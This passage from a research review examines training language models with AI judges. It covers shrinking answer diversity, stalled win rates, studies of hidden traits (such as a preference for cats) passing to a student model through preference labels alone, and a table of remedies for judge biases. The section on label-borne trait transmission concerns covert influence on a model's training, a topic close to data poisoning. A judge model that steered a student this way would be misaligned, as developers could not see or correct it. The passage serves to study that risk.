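Loss of variety also leaves the loop with less to train on. DNO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt with different scores, and it finds fewer of them each round. Tsai and colleagues' Mistral student yielded 63,978 new pairs in the first iteration, 50,911 in the second and 27,261 in the third. The number would also fall if the student's answers were all becoming good, and neither DNO study measured diversity.

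Progress stalled in several runs. With GPT-4o as judge, Mistral's raw win rate against the older GPT-4 fell from 40.2% to 37.9% in the last iteration, although it kept rising against GPT-4o. The raw win rate also fell slightly at the end of Rosset and colleagues' six-iteration run. Faulty labels may contribute. GPT-4o sometimes returned fewer scores than answers or numbered the scores inconsistently, and the affected prompts dropped out of training. Each setting was run only once, so it is hard to tell a real plateau from noise.

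### Traits that pass through labels

Length and style are visible in the answers, but a judge might also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the text it grades, which would be more troubling. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz et al., 2026) tested this with lists of numbers.

1. *Sample.* A Qwen2.5 7B student continues a number sequence in five ways.
2. *Judge.* A second copy of the model computes each list's log-probability twice, once under a neutral instruction and once under an instruction to love cats.
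3. *Pair.* The list whose log-probability rises most under the cat instruction becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest rise becomes the rejected answer.
4. *Train.* One student trains on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped.
5. *Ask.* Both students choose a favourite animal from five options.

The two students' preferences for the target animal differed by 13.3 points for cats, 13.2 for lions and 1.4 for pandas. A preference could have reached the student only through the labels, because the student had written all the numbers itself without any instruction about animals.

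According to the abstract, the effect strengthens over repeated rounds. This holds for SFT on the preferred lists, where the gaps were small but grew for all three animals, whereas a second round of DPO shrank the gaps to 8.2, 9.6 and 0.2. A more realistic judge, which read two lists and named its choice, gave weaker results. When the cat-loving judge was the ordinary model instructed to love cats, the student trained on its labels never showed a stronger preference for cats than the student trained on the swapped labels.

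Step 3 also makes transmission easier than it would be in practice, since subtracting the neutral score removes everything except the trait. Kim and Choi kept the full score and trained with GRPO. Their students, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. They compared pairs of runs whose judges favored different animals. In 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, text and animals, the students' preferences diverged in the same direction as the judges', at a threshold that allows about 5% of such findings to be false.

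The effects are tiny. A fairly typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal that students named when answering freely shifted in only two combinations. Judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers also influenced how some students described themselves. But two of the six clear shifts at the end of training went against the judge's preference, and the choices implied by the students' scores moved by at most one percentage point.

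In the tests most relevant to loops with a stronger judge, no combination met the threshold when the judge came from the other model family. None of the 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges met it either, even when judge and student belonged to the same family. These judges also preferred some numbers and words over others, but they favoured different lists from those that would have influenced the student. This evidence suggests that hidden transmission is mainly a concern when a model judges a copy of itself, as in self-rewarding training, and even there nobody has shown it with ordinary written verdicts on ordinary answers.

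### How well the remedies work

| Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Mix in maths problems with checkable answers (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Math500 at 57.3 instead of 35.0, with AlpacaEval slightly higher |
| Tell the judge to prefer very short answers (Guo and colleagues) | Length down from about 120 to 40 tokens, human rating down from 4.08 to 3.26 |
| Correct for length in the DPO loss (the 2024 scaling study) | No relief from over-optimisation |
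| Rewrite answers in a neutral style before grading (Li and colleagues) | Leakage down from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini |
| Calibrate the grader on held-out examples (Li and colleagues) | Excess errors in favour of its own students down from 17.8 to 7.3 points |

Training on tasks with checkable answers is the best-supported remedy. It preserved a skill that training on chatbot prompts alone had damaged, and it didn't lower scores on the benchmark for open-ended answers. But it only covers tasks with a definite answer, where graders were least biased to begin with.

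Li and colleagues tested their remedies only on grading, not on training. For calibration, they took comparisons that people had already judged and measured how much more often the grader wrongly chose its own student's answer than wrongly rejected it. Warning the grader about bias did not change this excess, and asking it to reason first reduced it only slightly, to 15.6 points. Paraphrasing the answers did not help in this test, which casts some doubt on whether rewriting their style helps.

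There is little direct evidence that using several judges helps. None of the studies above compared training the same student with a single judge and with a panel. Averaging scores cancels errors that differ between judges but keeps the ones they share, such as the common bias toward long answers. In Kim and Choi's experiments, an instruction to love one of two animals changed a judge's scores, and at least 96% of that effect was the same whichever animal it named. Averaging the two judges would therefore have kept nearly all of the effect. A panel would need judges that make different mistakes, and choosing different models doesn't guarantee that.

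Researchers have so far used human raters more to grade finished student models than to correct training while it runs. These checks are still valuable. Human raters showed that the very short answers in Guo and colleagues' study were worse, and a human evaluation on only 50 prompts was enough to confirm how Yuan and colleagues' iterations ranked. Neither of the two DNO studies reports a human comparison, so every published win rate for DNO, the method with the largest gains from a stronger judge, still comes from a GPT-4 model.
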